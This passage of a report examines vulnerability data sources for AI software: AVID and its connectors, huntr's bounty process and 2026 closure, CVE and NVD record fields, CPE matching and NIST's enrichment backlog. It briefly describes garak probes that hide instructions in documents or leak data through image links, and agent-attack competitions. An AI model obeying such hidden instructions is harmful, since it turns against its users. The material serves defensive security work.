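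Majumdar planned a release every one to two weeks. AVID's report numbers for 2026 had reached 709 when the newest reports in its list were dated 17 March, and at least 1,537 by 8 May, an increase of more than 800. That growth fits the plan, but one or two large imports could also have produced it. The sequence has gaps, so the number of records is somewhat lower than the highest report number.

### How the connectors fill the database

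Much of the growth comes from connectors, which are programs in avidtools that fetch data from another source and rearrange it into AVID's fields. To import a software flaw, a user gives the NVD connector a CVE ID. In its older documentation, AVID demonstrates this with CVE-2019-20634, which it calls the first CVE record for machine learning. The record describes a way to evade Proofpoint's email filter. A similar connector imports attacks from MITRE ATLAS. AVID's example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write offensive messages.

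Garak is a scanner that sends test prompts to a language model and scores the replies. It groups the prompts into probes, each testing for one kind of failure. Garak's *report (AVID)* gives a single command that converts a file of results into AVID's format. AVID publishes a separate report for each probe, so testing one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, produced 88 reports. The same probes produced another 88 for Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The number of reports in AVID is therefore a poor guide to the number of flaws it records.

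AVID takes benchmark results from Inspect, a framework for running AI evaluations. The reports include results from tests of whether models help with harmful tasks or have dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking.

Another connector drafts a report from a single web address. An AI agent reads the page and fills in the report's fields, and the contributor can then submit the result. Majumdar introduced the connector because almost all of AVID's early contributors found the long form a burden. The agent could misread a page, so the contributor still needs to check the draft against the source.

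AVID vets submissions before publishing them, but it still publishes some weak records. Its record for CVE-2023-46492, a flaw in MLDB.ai, lists the developer, the deployer and the name of the affected system as "n/a" (AVID, 2026). The connector probably copied these placeholders from the CVE record. The text of AVID's record names MLDB.ai, so someone who read it could have corrected the fields.

AVID also applies its new scope loosely to the imports. It adds a "reason for inclusion" to these records. For CVE-2022-2185, a flaw in GitLab, the reason is that many teams use GitLab to manage AI projects. That is true, but it would also justify including most of the software that programmers use. A company that already follows CVE records for GitLab gains little from a second record of the flaw.

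### AVID as a source of tickets

To open a ticket from an AVID record, Pellworth's scanner would need the same details that GitHub's advisory gave it for langchain-core. It would also need to know if someone later withdrew the record. The report that Giskard printed has no fields for a package URL, a version range, a fix or a withdrawal. AVID's sample records from 2026 have added places for CVSS scores and CWE labels, but they don't fill these gaps:

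| What a scanner needs | What the sample records contain |
|---|---|
| Package name and ecosystem | a plain name such as "GitLab" or "cvat", without an ecosystem |
| Affected versions | sometimes a sentence in the description |
| Fixed version | sometimes a sentence in the description |
| Withdrawal mark | no separate field |
| Date of last change | in vulnerability entries only |
| Severity | a CVSS score in some records |
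| Other identifiers | the CVE ID, and sometimes a link to GitHub's advisory |

In the GitLab record, AVID (2026) describes the affected versions in a sentence: from 14.0 up to but not including 14.10.5, from 15.0 up to 15.0.4, and from 15.1 up to 15.1.1. Anyone who runs GitLab can check their version against this in a few seconds, but a scanner would first have to extract the ranges from the prose, and the next record may word them differently. For the CVAT flaw, AVID (2026) gives only an instruction to upgrade to 2.19.0 or later.

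It is simpler and safer for the scanner to take package names and version ranges from GitHub than to have a language model extract versions from such sentences, though a model could probably do so for most of them. The CVAT record links to GitHub's advisory, GHSA-2c85-39cc-2px9, and GitHub already publishes this data in a form that programs can compare.

When AVID imports a CVE record, it keeps the original date in the "date reported" field. The GitLab record, for example, entered AVID in 2026 with a date of 1 July 2022. If Pellworth's tool searched each night for reports dated since the previous night, it would miss this record and most of AVID's other imports. The tool would have to keep a list of the identifiers it had already read, or check AVID's files for changes.

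AVID's records can appear long after a flaw becomes public. A company that waited for AVID would have learned of the GitLab flaw more than three years after GitLab fixed it. Dozens of the flaws in the 2026 release had been public since March or April 2025. Pellworth upgraded langchain-core within a day because its tool read GitHub's advisories, and AVID couldn't have supported a response nearly that fast.

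AVID also has no evident way to notify scanners that a record was wrong. Its list of 2026 reports skips R0201 and R0252 without explanation. AVID may never have used those numbers, or it may have removed the records. If a report disappeared after a tool had opened a ticket for it, the tool couldn't determine whether the problem had gone away or the file had moved.

The data is easier to get, because AVID keeps its vulnerabilities and reports in a public GitHub repository. A program can download them all and later fetch the changes. The toolkit saves records as JSON, a standard text format that most programming languages can read. *AI Vulnerability Database* (2025), from the security company VulnCheck, announced an index of AVID's records, called avidml-advs, among the company's other sources of security data. The index could save work for a company that already uses VulnCheck, but it will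 lack any package name that AVID didn't record unless VulnCheck adds it.

AVID is therefore unsuitable as the feed that opens tickets for ordinary software flaws. It could still help sort tickets that another feed has opened. Pellworth's tool could look up each ticket's CVE ID in AVID and, if it finds a match, add an "AI" label and notify the people responsible for the chatbot. The label would sometimes be wrong, because AVID includes general tools such as GitLab, but a wrong label does less harm than a wrong version range.

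### Measurements of model behaviour

AVID is more valuable for information that the CVE list does not collect. A CVE record describes a flaw that somebody has already judged to be a vulnerability, whereas an AVID report can contain the result of a test on a particular model, with the metric and data behind it, so that readers can judge whether it shows a vulnerability.

Pellworth could use AVID's reports to compare the models it is considering for its chatbot before it pays for its own tests. Some of garak's probes hide instructions in ordinary documents such as reports and résumés, as an attacker might do in a claim. Other probes test whether a model can be made to leak data through a link to an image. AVID also has results from March 2026 for six models on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when answering questions.

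The results apply to the models as the testers ran them, and Pellworth's own instructions, documents and filters could make its chatbot safer or less safe than the model alone. BBQ also doesn't test whether the chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in poor English. A result can go out of date if the provider changes the model. A name such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which appears in several AVID reports, at least identifies a dated version.

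AVID uses the type Detection when a result crosses a threshold. It lists garak's 2026 results as Measurements, which do not necessarily mean that the model failed. If Pellworth opened a ticket for every report about gpt-oss-20b, it could get 88 tickets, some for tests that the model had passed.

Pellworth would do better to run garak on its own chatbot and decide in advance what result is unacceptable. Garak calculates the average pass rate for each probe, so a program could open a ticket when the rate for hidden instructions falls below, say, 95%. The ticket would contain the failed prompts and replies. After changing the model, the instructions or the filters, the team could rerun the probe, and a person could compare the results before closing the ticket. Pellworth could save both results in AVID's format and submit them to AVID if they might help other users of the model.

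## huntr: how bounty reports became advisories, and why intake closed

AVID copies most of its entries on software flaws from records others have published. For open-source AI software, many of those records began at huntr, a bug bounty platform (a website that pays researchers for reporting security flaws). The langchain-core flaw in Pellworth's chatbot also reached the library's maintainers through huntr.

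Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 as huntr.dev, and at first it covered all kinds of open-source software. The CVE Program's *New CNA* (2021) announced that huntr could assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities that researchers reported to it in other people's code. By 2022 it was the fifth-largest CNA, according to Protect AI, an AI security company that bought huntr in August 2023. Protect AI limited the platform to software that affects AI systems, and huntr advised the maintainers of all other projects to save their data elsewhere. In July 2025 huntr passed to the security company Palo Alto Networks.

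### From a report to a payment

A researcher first filled in a form and attached a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack such as a short script. According to huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, only the researcher, the maintainers huntr contacted and huntr's administrators could see the report at this stage. Huntr invited the maintainer to decide whether the flaw was real. If the maintainer didn't answer, huntr's staff decided within 45 days.

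huntr automatically queued each report, along with any CVE record, for publication 90 days after submission. Maintainers could ask for a reasonable extension, but the guidelines did not require huntr to wait for a fix before publishing. GitHub published the langchain-core advisory only 19 days after the researcher submitted the report.

If a maintainer accepted a report but did not want a CVE ID for it, huntr generally respected that decision, though it could overrule the maintainer if the flaw was a significant risk to a large number of users. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) describes a more specific rule, under which huntr needed the maintainer's permission unless the project was among the most popular 40% on GitHub. Under either rule, the maintainer of a small package could keep a real flaw out of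 the CVE list.

Huntr also marked some kinds of report as informational unless the maintainer asked for a full review. These included reports about libraries that load pickle files on the user's own computer, except when strangers could upload such a file over a network. Huntr's test was stricter than the CVE rules, under which unsafe loading can count as a vulnerability even if strangers can't upload a file that way.

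The researcher received a bounty once the maintainer or huntr validated the report, and whoever fixed the flaw could receive a second one. Huntr's *Terms of Service* put the second bounty at about a quarter of the first and allowed two months for payment. Ayala and colleagues looked up the bounties for 1,000 randomly chosen reports, mostly from before huntr's move to AI, and found an average of about $57 for reports with a CVE ID and $55 for the rest. Fixes averaged less than $10. After the move, huntr offered up to ten times as much for flaws that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data.

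In return, researchers agreed to keep a flaw secret until huntr or the project published it. They also agreed not to contact the maintainer through any other channel while huntr was handling the report.

### From huntr to CVE, NVD and GitHub

A published huntr report listed the project, severity, dates and any CVE ID, and included the proof of concept and the discussion with the maintainer. Ayala and colleagues read 250 bounty reports with CVE IDs from huntr and a similar platform, HackerOne. The main proof was a video or screenshots in 32% of the reports, a step-by-step guide in 30%, and a script or similar input in most of the others. The researcher and the maintainer had discussed the flaw in 63% of the reports. Most of this detail doesn't appear in the CVE record.

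When huntr assigned the ID, it also published the record in the CVE list, and NVD then copied it. GitHub imported the record from NVD as an unreviewed advisory and alerted projects that used the affected package only after its staff had reviewed the advisory. In the data of Ayala and colleagues, which mostly covers 2021 to 2023, 65% of the bounty reports with an NVD entry reached NVD within a day, and another 18% within two weeks.

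Ayala and colleagues found 47 CVE IDs with no NVD entry in their sample of bounty reports and GitHub advisories. MITRE told them that for 27 of these, the responsible CNA had not yet published the record. One of the 47 was CVE-2021-3902, for a critical flaw in dompdf, a program that converts web pages to PDF. The flaw had been public since October 2021, but two years later its CVE entry was still an empty placeholder, so NVD and GitHub had nothing to copy. Of 100 popular projects that used dompdf, 61 still allowed an affected version. A scanner that relied on NVD or GitHub would not have opened a ticket for any of those 61.

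The number of records under huntr's name is only a rough measure of its output. RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the @huntrdev CNA?* counts 1,582 CVE records from huntr's years of general open-source work, and its *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?* counts 758 since 2023. Neither figure includes, for example, the langchain-core flaw, because GitHub assigned its CVE ID. The 758 have an average severity of 7.3 out of 10, and 154 are critical. None is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, although CISA can list only the attacks it learns about.

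### How AI projects handled the reports

Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 huntr reports and compared reports about AI projects, from September 2023 to February 2025, with older reports about other software. Nearly three quarters of the AI vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The three most common types were all ordinary software flaws. Path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the folder it should use, was the most common at 11%, followed by poor access control and denial of service.

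| Measure | AI projects | Other projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time to review | 85.7 days | shorter |
| Vulnerabilities with a fix | 50.5% | 99.7% |
| CVE IDs missing from NVD | 44.4% | not given |

Ayala and Garcia conclude that flaws in AI software are harder to fix. That may be true, but huntr's rules probably explain part of the difference. Huntr published reports automatically after 90 days, and the AI reports took 86 days on average, with four fifths taking between one and three months. The average may therefore reflect huntr's deadline more than the maintainers' speed.

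The fix rates have a similar problem. After the 2023 sale, huntr said its first goal was to review reports more consistently and publish them when a maintainer did not cooperate. If most older reports of unfixed flaws stayed private, Ayala and Garcia could not have collected them, and nearly every flaw in the older group would appear to have a fix. The true gap in fix rates is therefore probably smaller than 49 percentage points.

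Half of the AI vulnerabilities were public without a fix, so Pellworth's team could not resolve a ticket for one of these by upgrading. The team would have to restrict access to the vulnerable server, turn off the feature or replace the package, and then either keep the ticket open or record that it had accepted the remaining risk.

The earlier study's explanation, that CNAs had reserved IDs without publishing the records, fits the missing NVD entries better than NIST's 2024 backlog, which Ayala and Garcia cite as a partial cause. The backlog mainly delayed enrichment, and an unenriched record still appears in NVD. If the gaps do come from unpublished records, huntr may have caused many of them.

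### Sightline and the Insights DB

Two other databases from huntr's owners are easy to confuse with it. Sightline was Protect AI's commercial database of vulnerabilities in AI software. When it launched Sightline in May 2024, Protect AI advertised warnings an average of 30 days before a flaw appeared in NVD. The Sightline site offered paying customers early access to flaws that already had a fix, instructions for repairing them, and templates for finding vulnerable servers on a network.

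Huntr's terms gave Protect AI the right to share researchers' reports with anyone, so the company could have used reports that were still private to supply Sightline. A Sightline customer with a month's warning of a flaw could upgrade before attackers read the advisory. Pellworth, which uses free feeds, would have learned of the flaw on the day it became public.

Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes the Insights DB, which lists every public model on Hugging Face as safe, unsafe or suspicious based on scans of the model files. Anyone who disagrees with a result can report it as incorrect. The company credits huntr's researchers with discovering many of the attack methods that the scans detect.

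An Insights DB result applies to one model, not to a software package, so it is less useful to Pellworth's scanner than to a developer checking whether a model file might run malicious code before downloading it.

### The closure in 2026

Huntr ended the open-source programme in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 June | launch of huntr's new competitions |
| 30 June | no new reports on open-source software |
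| 31 July | all open-source reports locked; unprocessed ones stay private and earn no bounty |
| 30 August | end of the period of assured access to old reports |
| End of October | no guarantee that old data remains available after this |

Besides the burden of triage on maintainers, Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* cites long waits, duplicate reports and arguments over severity scores.

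There is good evidence that the burden was real. Huntr's page *mlflow / mlflow*, which covers a popular tool for managing machine-learning projects, lists 31 reports dated between 31 March and 30 April 2026. Huntr marked 24 of them as duplicates and three as not applicable, and the researchers withdrew the other four, one of which was titled "Test Title". Several people reported the same incomplete fix for an earlier flaw. A duplicate can describe a real flaw, but someone still has to read it to identify it as a duplicate.

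The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, took a harsher view. In *huntr.com discontinued*, it announced that it would no longer accept reports from the platform because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports Apache receives from any source now involve a language model, but it found huntr's especially sloppy. Huntr's researchers also bypassed Apache's documented process, and huntr lacked a good API for managing reports. Apache told huntr of its decision and got no response.

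Apache suspects that language models and the closure of other bounty programmes both contributed to the flood of reports. Google paused its open-source programme in October 2026 after a rise in invalid automated reports, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The complaints about triage and duplicates in Huntr's announcement are consistent with Apache's account, though Huntr doesn't blame AI-written reports there.

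Palo Alto Networks also had a commercial reason for the change. In the new competitions, researchers attack an AI agent, such as a mock stockbroker's assistant, in an isolated environment that huntr controls. Software detects whether an attack has worked, and a researcher's final rank determines the prize. Huntr links the competitions to Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' product for protecting AI systems. Huntr's *Participation Terms* assign the rights in each successful attack to Palo Alto Networks and forbid the researcher from disclosing it to third parties.

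The competitions are therefore unlikely to replace huntr's advisories. Nobody outside huntr has the mock assistants installed.

Huntr kept one older programme open, for flaws in the file formats that store AI models. It covers files that run an attacker's code when loaded, and backdoors hidden in the models. Huntr's *New top bounty* lists bounties of up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files and $3,000 for other formats, with a review within 45 days. Huntr plans to turn this programme into competitions too, after giving ample notice, but does not appear to have announced a date as of early December 2026.

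This programme may still lead to some advisories, although huntr does not promise a CVE ID or a publication date. A huntr researcher, Mevlüt Akçam, found that a malformed model file could run code in Keras, Google's machine-learning framework. According to huntr, Google then filed CVE-2025-1550. The record was for Keras itself, so scanners could match it.

### Records that survive

The CVE records that huntr published do not depend on its website. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-418* (2026) describes a flaw in MLflow's built-in assistant that let a malicious web page run commands on a user's computer. The entry lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version and the CVE ID and GitHub's identifier as aliases. It links to NVD, the change in MLflow's code and the original huntr report. If the huntr link stops working, a scanner can still match the flaw and a developer can still read the fix.

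OSV's *MLflow Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026) has the same kinds of link for a flaw with a 2023 CVE ID. Losing the huntr page could matter more here because the advisory's description is a single sentence. The proof of concept and the discussion with the maintainer may exist nowhere else. Pellworth might need them to test whether a flaw affects its configuration or whether a workaround stops the attack. For any open ticket with a huntr link, the team should save a copy of the report if the page still loads, and use the CVE ID as the ticket's permanent reference.

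The reports that huntr locked on 31 July are a more serious loss, because some of them probably describe real flaws that no public feed lists. Maintainers could export the reports while they had access, and some may have fixed the flaws since. Researchers can still send their reports directly to the projects. Huntr's old terms restricted this, but the main penalties were losing the bounty and the huntr account, and huntr will pay no more bounties for these reports. Apache invites researchers to resubmit through its official channel and include the huntr report's identifier.

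### Who assigns the IDs now

Each project now needs its own way of receiving reports. In 2024 LangChain's *Updated security policy* named huntr as the project's partner. LangChain now takes reports through Intigriti, another bounty platform, where it had accepted 25 of 190 submissions by early December 2026. It currently offers no bounties for its open-source projects and excludes prompt injection unless the attack exploits a flaw in LangChain's code, as the December 2025 attack did. LangChain publishes all its advisories on GitHub, so Pellworth's scanner can keep using the same source.

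Huntr recommended that other maintainers also move to GitHub's advisories, where they can discuss a report privately and GitHub can assign the CVE ID, as it did for langchain-core. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure* warns that if a project gives no instructions for reporting flaws, a researcher may describe one in a public message, where attackers can read it before a fix exists.

Researchers who can't get an ID through the project have other options. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, can assign IDs to flaws it discovers in software that no other CNA covers. VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority* invites outside researchers to submit flaws and request IDs. MITRE also accepts requests, but none of these options replaces huntr's bounties.

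The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lists "discontinued bug bounty areas" among the software that participating AI companies should test first. If a company finds a flaw in a project without its own CNA, it must let the maintainers choose who assigns the ID, but it can assign one itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. The pilot initially lasts six months, so this may be a temporary source of records.

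Pellworth's scanner never read huntr directly, so Pellworth doesn't need to reconfigure it. But huntr had been publishing almost one CVE record a day, by RadicalNotion.AI's count, and nobody has promised to match that rate. If Pellworth's chatbot team gets fewer tickets in 2027, that may be because fewer people are looking for flaws in the packages the team uses.

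## CVE and NVD: what a record holds and what is no longer added

Huntr's closure may reduce the number of CVE records about AI packages, but the CVE list as a whole is growing faster than ever. The 2026 total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026), compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. NIST can't add details to so many records, so scanners depend more on what the CNA wrote.

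### The fields of a CVE record

A CVE record begins with its ID, its state, the name of the CNA and the dates the CNA reserved, published and last changed it. The state is "reserved" until the CNA publishes the details. It becomes "rejected" if the record turns out to be invalid, for example because it duplicates another.

The rest of the record consists of containers, one for each organisation that supplies information. The CNA's container has fields for a description, the affected products and versions, the weakness class, links and a severity score. Organisations that the CVE Program has authorised can add their own containers, but they can't edit the CNA's.

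CVE-2023-48022 concerns Ray, an open-source framework from the company Anyscale that spreads AI work across many computers. Anyone who can reach Ray's job submission API over a network can make the computers run code, without logging in. MITRE was the CNA, and MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) shows how much a CNA can leave out:

| Field | MITRE's container | CISA's container |
|---|---|---|
| Description | two versions of Ray, the attack and Anyscale's objection | none |
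| Vendor and product | "n/a" | anyscale, ray |
| Affected versions | "n/a" | 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 |
| CPE names | none | one for each version |
| Weakness class | "n/a" | CWE-918 |
| CVSS score | none | 9.8 (critical) |
| Links | five | none |
| Tag | "disputed" | none |

A person can identify Ray and both versions from MITRE's description, but a scanner reads the product and version fields, where MITRE entered "n/a".

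CISA filled these gaps through Vulnrichment, an enrichment programme it launched in May 2024. Its analysts also answer three questions from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that helps organisations decide how urgently to act. For Ray, CISA answered that a demonstration of the attack existed, that attackers could automate it, and that they could take complete control of the software. Researchers reported real attacks in March 2024, but the first answer was still "poc" (proof of concept) when CISA last changed its container in June. A tool that relied on that field would have treated the attack as theoretical.

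The weakness class CISA assigned, CWE-918, is also doubtful. It covers tricking a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf, but here the attacker simply submits a job.

Many CNAs, including GitHub for langchain-core, do better than MITRE did here. Nearly 80% of CVE Program participants included severity scores by August 2025, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

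A supplier can also add information about its own products to another CNA's record. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* covers a flaw in vLLM, an open-source server for running language models. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in some of its products, added a list of those products with package names and an affected or unaffected status for each. It marked the package `rhaii/vllm-cpu-rhel9` as affected and `rhaiis/vllm-cpu-rhel9` as unaffected. The names differ by one letter, so a tool that accepts approximate matches could easily confuse them.

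### What NVD adds

NVD copies a CVE record within about an hour of publication. If NIST decides to enrich it, an analyst reads the linked pages, labels them (as "Exploit", for example) and searches the web for other public information. The analyst chooses a weakness class from a shortened version of the CWE list, adds a CVSS score if nobody has supplied one, and writes the list of affected products in CPE form. A second analyst checks the work before NVD publishes it.

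CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a copy of NVD's entry for the Ray flaw, includes the answers behind its CVSS score of 9.8. The attack works over a network, is not complex, and needs neither an account nor a user's help. Under CVSS version 3.1, each answer has a fixed weight, and multiplying them gives the ease of attack:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high in all three cases. Each "high" has a weight of 0.56, which leaves 0.44:

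6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. If the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, the formula calculates harm slightly differently and multiplies the total by 1.08. GitHub judged that this applied to langchain-core, but NIST did not.

Analysts spend more time on the CPE list than on any other part of the work. Suppliers often format CPE names incorrectly, and the inspectors found that outsiders could propose names for NIST's dictionary only by email. CISA stopped writing CPE lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long. That left NIST as the only US government source of them.

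### How a scanner uses a CPE name

Suppose Pellworth's analysts run a language model on the company's own server with vLLM 0.21.0. For CVE-2026-41523, NIST added this name:

`cpe:2.3:a:vllm:vllm:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

The "2.3" is the version of the naming standard, and "a" stands for application, as opposed to an operating system or hardware. The vendor and product follow, both "vllm" here. The eight asterisks each mean "any" and fill the fields for version, update, edition, language and four further details. NIST stores the version limit beside the name, in this case all versions before 0.22.0.

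The scanner searches its inventory for an application whose vendor and product are both "vllm". It then compares the versions and creates a finding because 0.21.0 is lower than 0.22.0. If the inventory listed the vendor as "vllm-project", the name of the project's GitHub account, an exact comparison would fail.

The finding could still be irrelevant to Pellworth, because an attacker can exploit the flaw only if vLLM runs in Python's optimised mode, which skips the safety check. NIST's product list doesn't include this condition, so Pellworth's team would have to find out whether it starts the server in that mode.

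When NVD has no CPE list for a record, a scanner that depends on NVD has nothing to compare and creates no finding. It may not show an error either, so the result can look the same as for a server without the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-73555 Detail* (2026) describes a less serious vLLM flaw that lets strangers obtain the server's username and file paths from error messages. GitHub published the record on 13 August 2026. By 24 August, NVD still had no CPE list for it, although the description gave the fixed version, 0.26.0.

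### The backlog

NVD mostly kept up with new records until February 2024, when its contract for analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that meeting that deadline required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

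The inspectors blame NIST's planning for much of this. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not compete for the next contract, but the replacement team was not fully trained until November 2024. CISA had also paid almost $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of NVD's funding, but did not renew its support in 2024. The manager responsible for NVD was unwilling to ask NIST for more money.

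After CISA started Vulnrichment, CISA and NIST used the same contractor and duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times by the end of 2025. NIST was slow to use CISA's results because NVD's software couldn't show which agency had supplied them.

CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

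The same article gives a forecast by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco of 70,135 records for 2026. SC Media (2026) reported that the count had already reached 67,000 by 18 September, when a newer projection put the year's total at about 96,000. That projection was also too low, because CNAs published roughly 33,000 more records in the following two months, or about 540 a day, twice the average rate earlier in the year. NIST's 2025 output, its highest ever, would cover about two fifths of the 2026 total.

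### The change of 15 April 2026

Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to records in three groups:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as defined under Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order on cybersecurity

NIST aims to enrich a record within one business day of its entry in the KEV catalogue. It had previously taken longer for 34% of the 226 KEV entries that the inspectors checked. All other new records still appear in NVD, but with the status "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, which it will provide as resources allow.

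NIST gave the same status to backlogged records that NVD had published before 1 March 2026. It may return to some of them under the new criteria.

It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, although an analyst may still add one if the evidence doesn't support the CNA's score. NIST's first analysis of CVE-2026-41523 added only the CPE name. If the langchain-core flaw had appeared under this policy, Pellworth would probably have seen only GitHub's 9.3 and the shorter deadline.

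The inspectors had recommended fewer second scores, partly because scoring depends heavily on judgement. Three of their own specialists scored a sample of flaws, two to each flaw, and the pairs gave identical answers for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12%. The 12% figure overstates the disagreement about severity, since different answers can lead to similar scores. NIST replied that its own analysts have months of training and check each other's work. It also warned that suppliers may score their own products too leniently, but gave the inspectors no evidence of this.

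NIST used to re-analyse every enriched record that somebody later modified. It now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects the data it had added. An error in a product list, such as the wrong package name that NIST first gave for langchain-core, could therefore last longer unless a user reports it.

### Status labels

NIST renamed its status labels in April, but its API, through which programs request records, keeps the old names. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* gives both:

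| Label on the website | Label in the API | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Received | NVD has recently copied the record |
| Awaiting Enrichment | Awaiting Analysis | NIST has marked it for enrichment |
| Undergoing Enrichment | Undergoing Analysis | an analyst is working on it |
| Enriched | Analyzed | the work is complete |
| Modified After Enrichment | Modified | somebody has changed the record since, so NIST's additions may be out of date |
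| Not Scheduled | Deferred | NIST has no current plan to enrich it |
| Rejected | Rejected | the CVE Program does not accept the record |

The NVD may never analyze a record marked "Deferred", even though the word suggests it will do so later. If Pellworth's tool waited for the status "Analyzed" before opening a ticket, it would never open tickets for some vulnerabilities.

The labels have also confused people who track the backlog. In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) reported 123,755 "Not Scheduled" records on 15 April and 46,788 on 7 May. The number fell in four steps of almost 20,000, and Jericho asked where the records had gone.

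Most of the fall was probably relabelling. NIST had announced that it would move all records it had deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment", a category Jericho had left out of the comparison. It planned to do this in batches over two weeks, though they took a little longer. The remaining 46,788 are a better measure of what NIST had set aside.

### Which AI software NIST still covers

Few AI flaws qualify through the KEV catalogue, which includes none of huntr's recent records. One that does is CVE-2025-62593, a different flaw in Ray that attackers can reach through a web browser. CISA added it on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to install the fix or stop using Ray, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

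The federal-use criterion could cover far more AI software, but NIST has not published a list of the products that meet it. If one agency runs vLLM, every vLLM flaw might qualify, and a company outside the government would have no way to check.

The definition of critical software covers products that have, or directly depend on, a component with at least one of several attributes. These include running with elevated privileges, having direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, and controlling access to data. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists some of the product categories, such as operating systems, container environments and identity management systems. AI frameworks do not obviously fit any of these.

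Ray has the best case under the attributes because it is designed to control computing resources across many machines. A model server such as vLLM could qualify for similar reasons. MLflow might qualify if it controls access to a company's models and data. LangChain has a weaker claim because it is a library that other programs include. A critical program may depend on LangChain, but that doesn't make LangChain critical, because under the definition a product qualifies through the components it uses. LangChain could still qualify through federal use.

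The way NIST has handled individual records fits this interpretation only loosely. It added a product list to CVE-2026-41523 within two days and completed its work on another vLLM flaw, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*. NIST appears to treat vLLM as a priority, yet CVE-2026-73555 had no product list after eleven days. NIST may put milder flaws lower in the queue, or it may not have classified the record yet.

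NVD's *CVE-2026-40087* (2026) concerns a flaw in how LangChain's langchain-core fills in text templates. GitHub published the record on 9 April, and by 2 May it still had only GitHub's weakness class. These records are too few to establish a rule but are reason enough not to rely on NVD for tickets about AI packages. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* warns that the change hurts companies whose scanners need CPE data. Tenable sells scanning tools, but the warning follows from how such scanners work.

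### The dispute over Ray

The "disputed" tag on CVE-2023-48022 means somebody with authority, usually the supplier, does not accept that the flaw is a vulnerability. The record stays valid, unlike a rejected one.

Two days after MITRE published the record, Anyscale explained its objection in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). The company says that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send and that anyone who can reach a Ray cluster is supposed to be able to run code on it, so users must secure the surrounding network to keep strangers out. Anyscale had fixed the other four flaws that researchers reported at the time, but it did not consider the missing login a vulnerability or even a bug. It feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect the network. It still accepted that a login could be useful as an extra layer of protection and promised to add one.

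The argument is consistent, and Ray's documentation did warn users. But the CVE rules favour assigning an ID when people other than the supplier need to act, and here the supplier expected its users to provide all the protection, which many had not done.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had used the flaw to compromise thousands of Ray servers, steal secrets and mine cryptocurrency. TechTarget wrote at the time that Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation, but Anyscale later acknowledged that Oligo had contacted it with evidence. In its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale described the clusters as misconfigured and released a program that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to outsiders. It warned that a clean result does not guarantee that every port is closed.

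The number of victims is uncertain. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported only 315 affected machines worldwide on 28 March 2024. Censys, which scans the internet, may have counted differently from Oligo, and some owners may have closed their servers after the news.

The attacks continued. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that turned Ray clusters into a network for mining cryptocurrency and attacking other clusters. The campaign may have begun in September 2024. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and within days they were distributing their programs through GitHub.

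Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo also found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand. Some are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the number of victims, but it suggests that many users still ignore Anyscale's advice.

### How scanners handled the dispute

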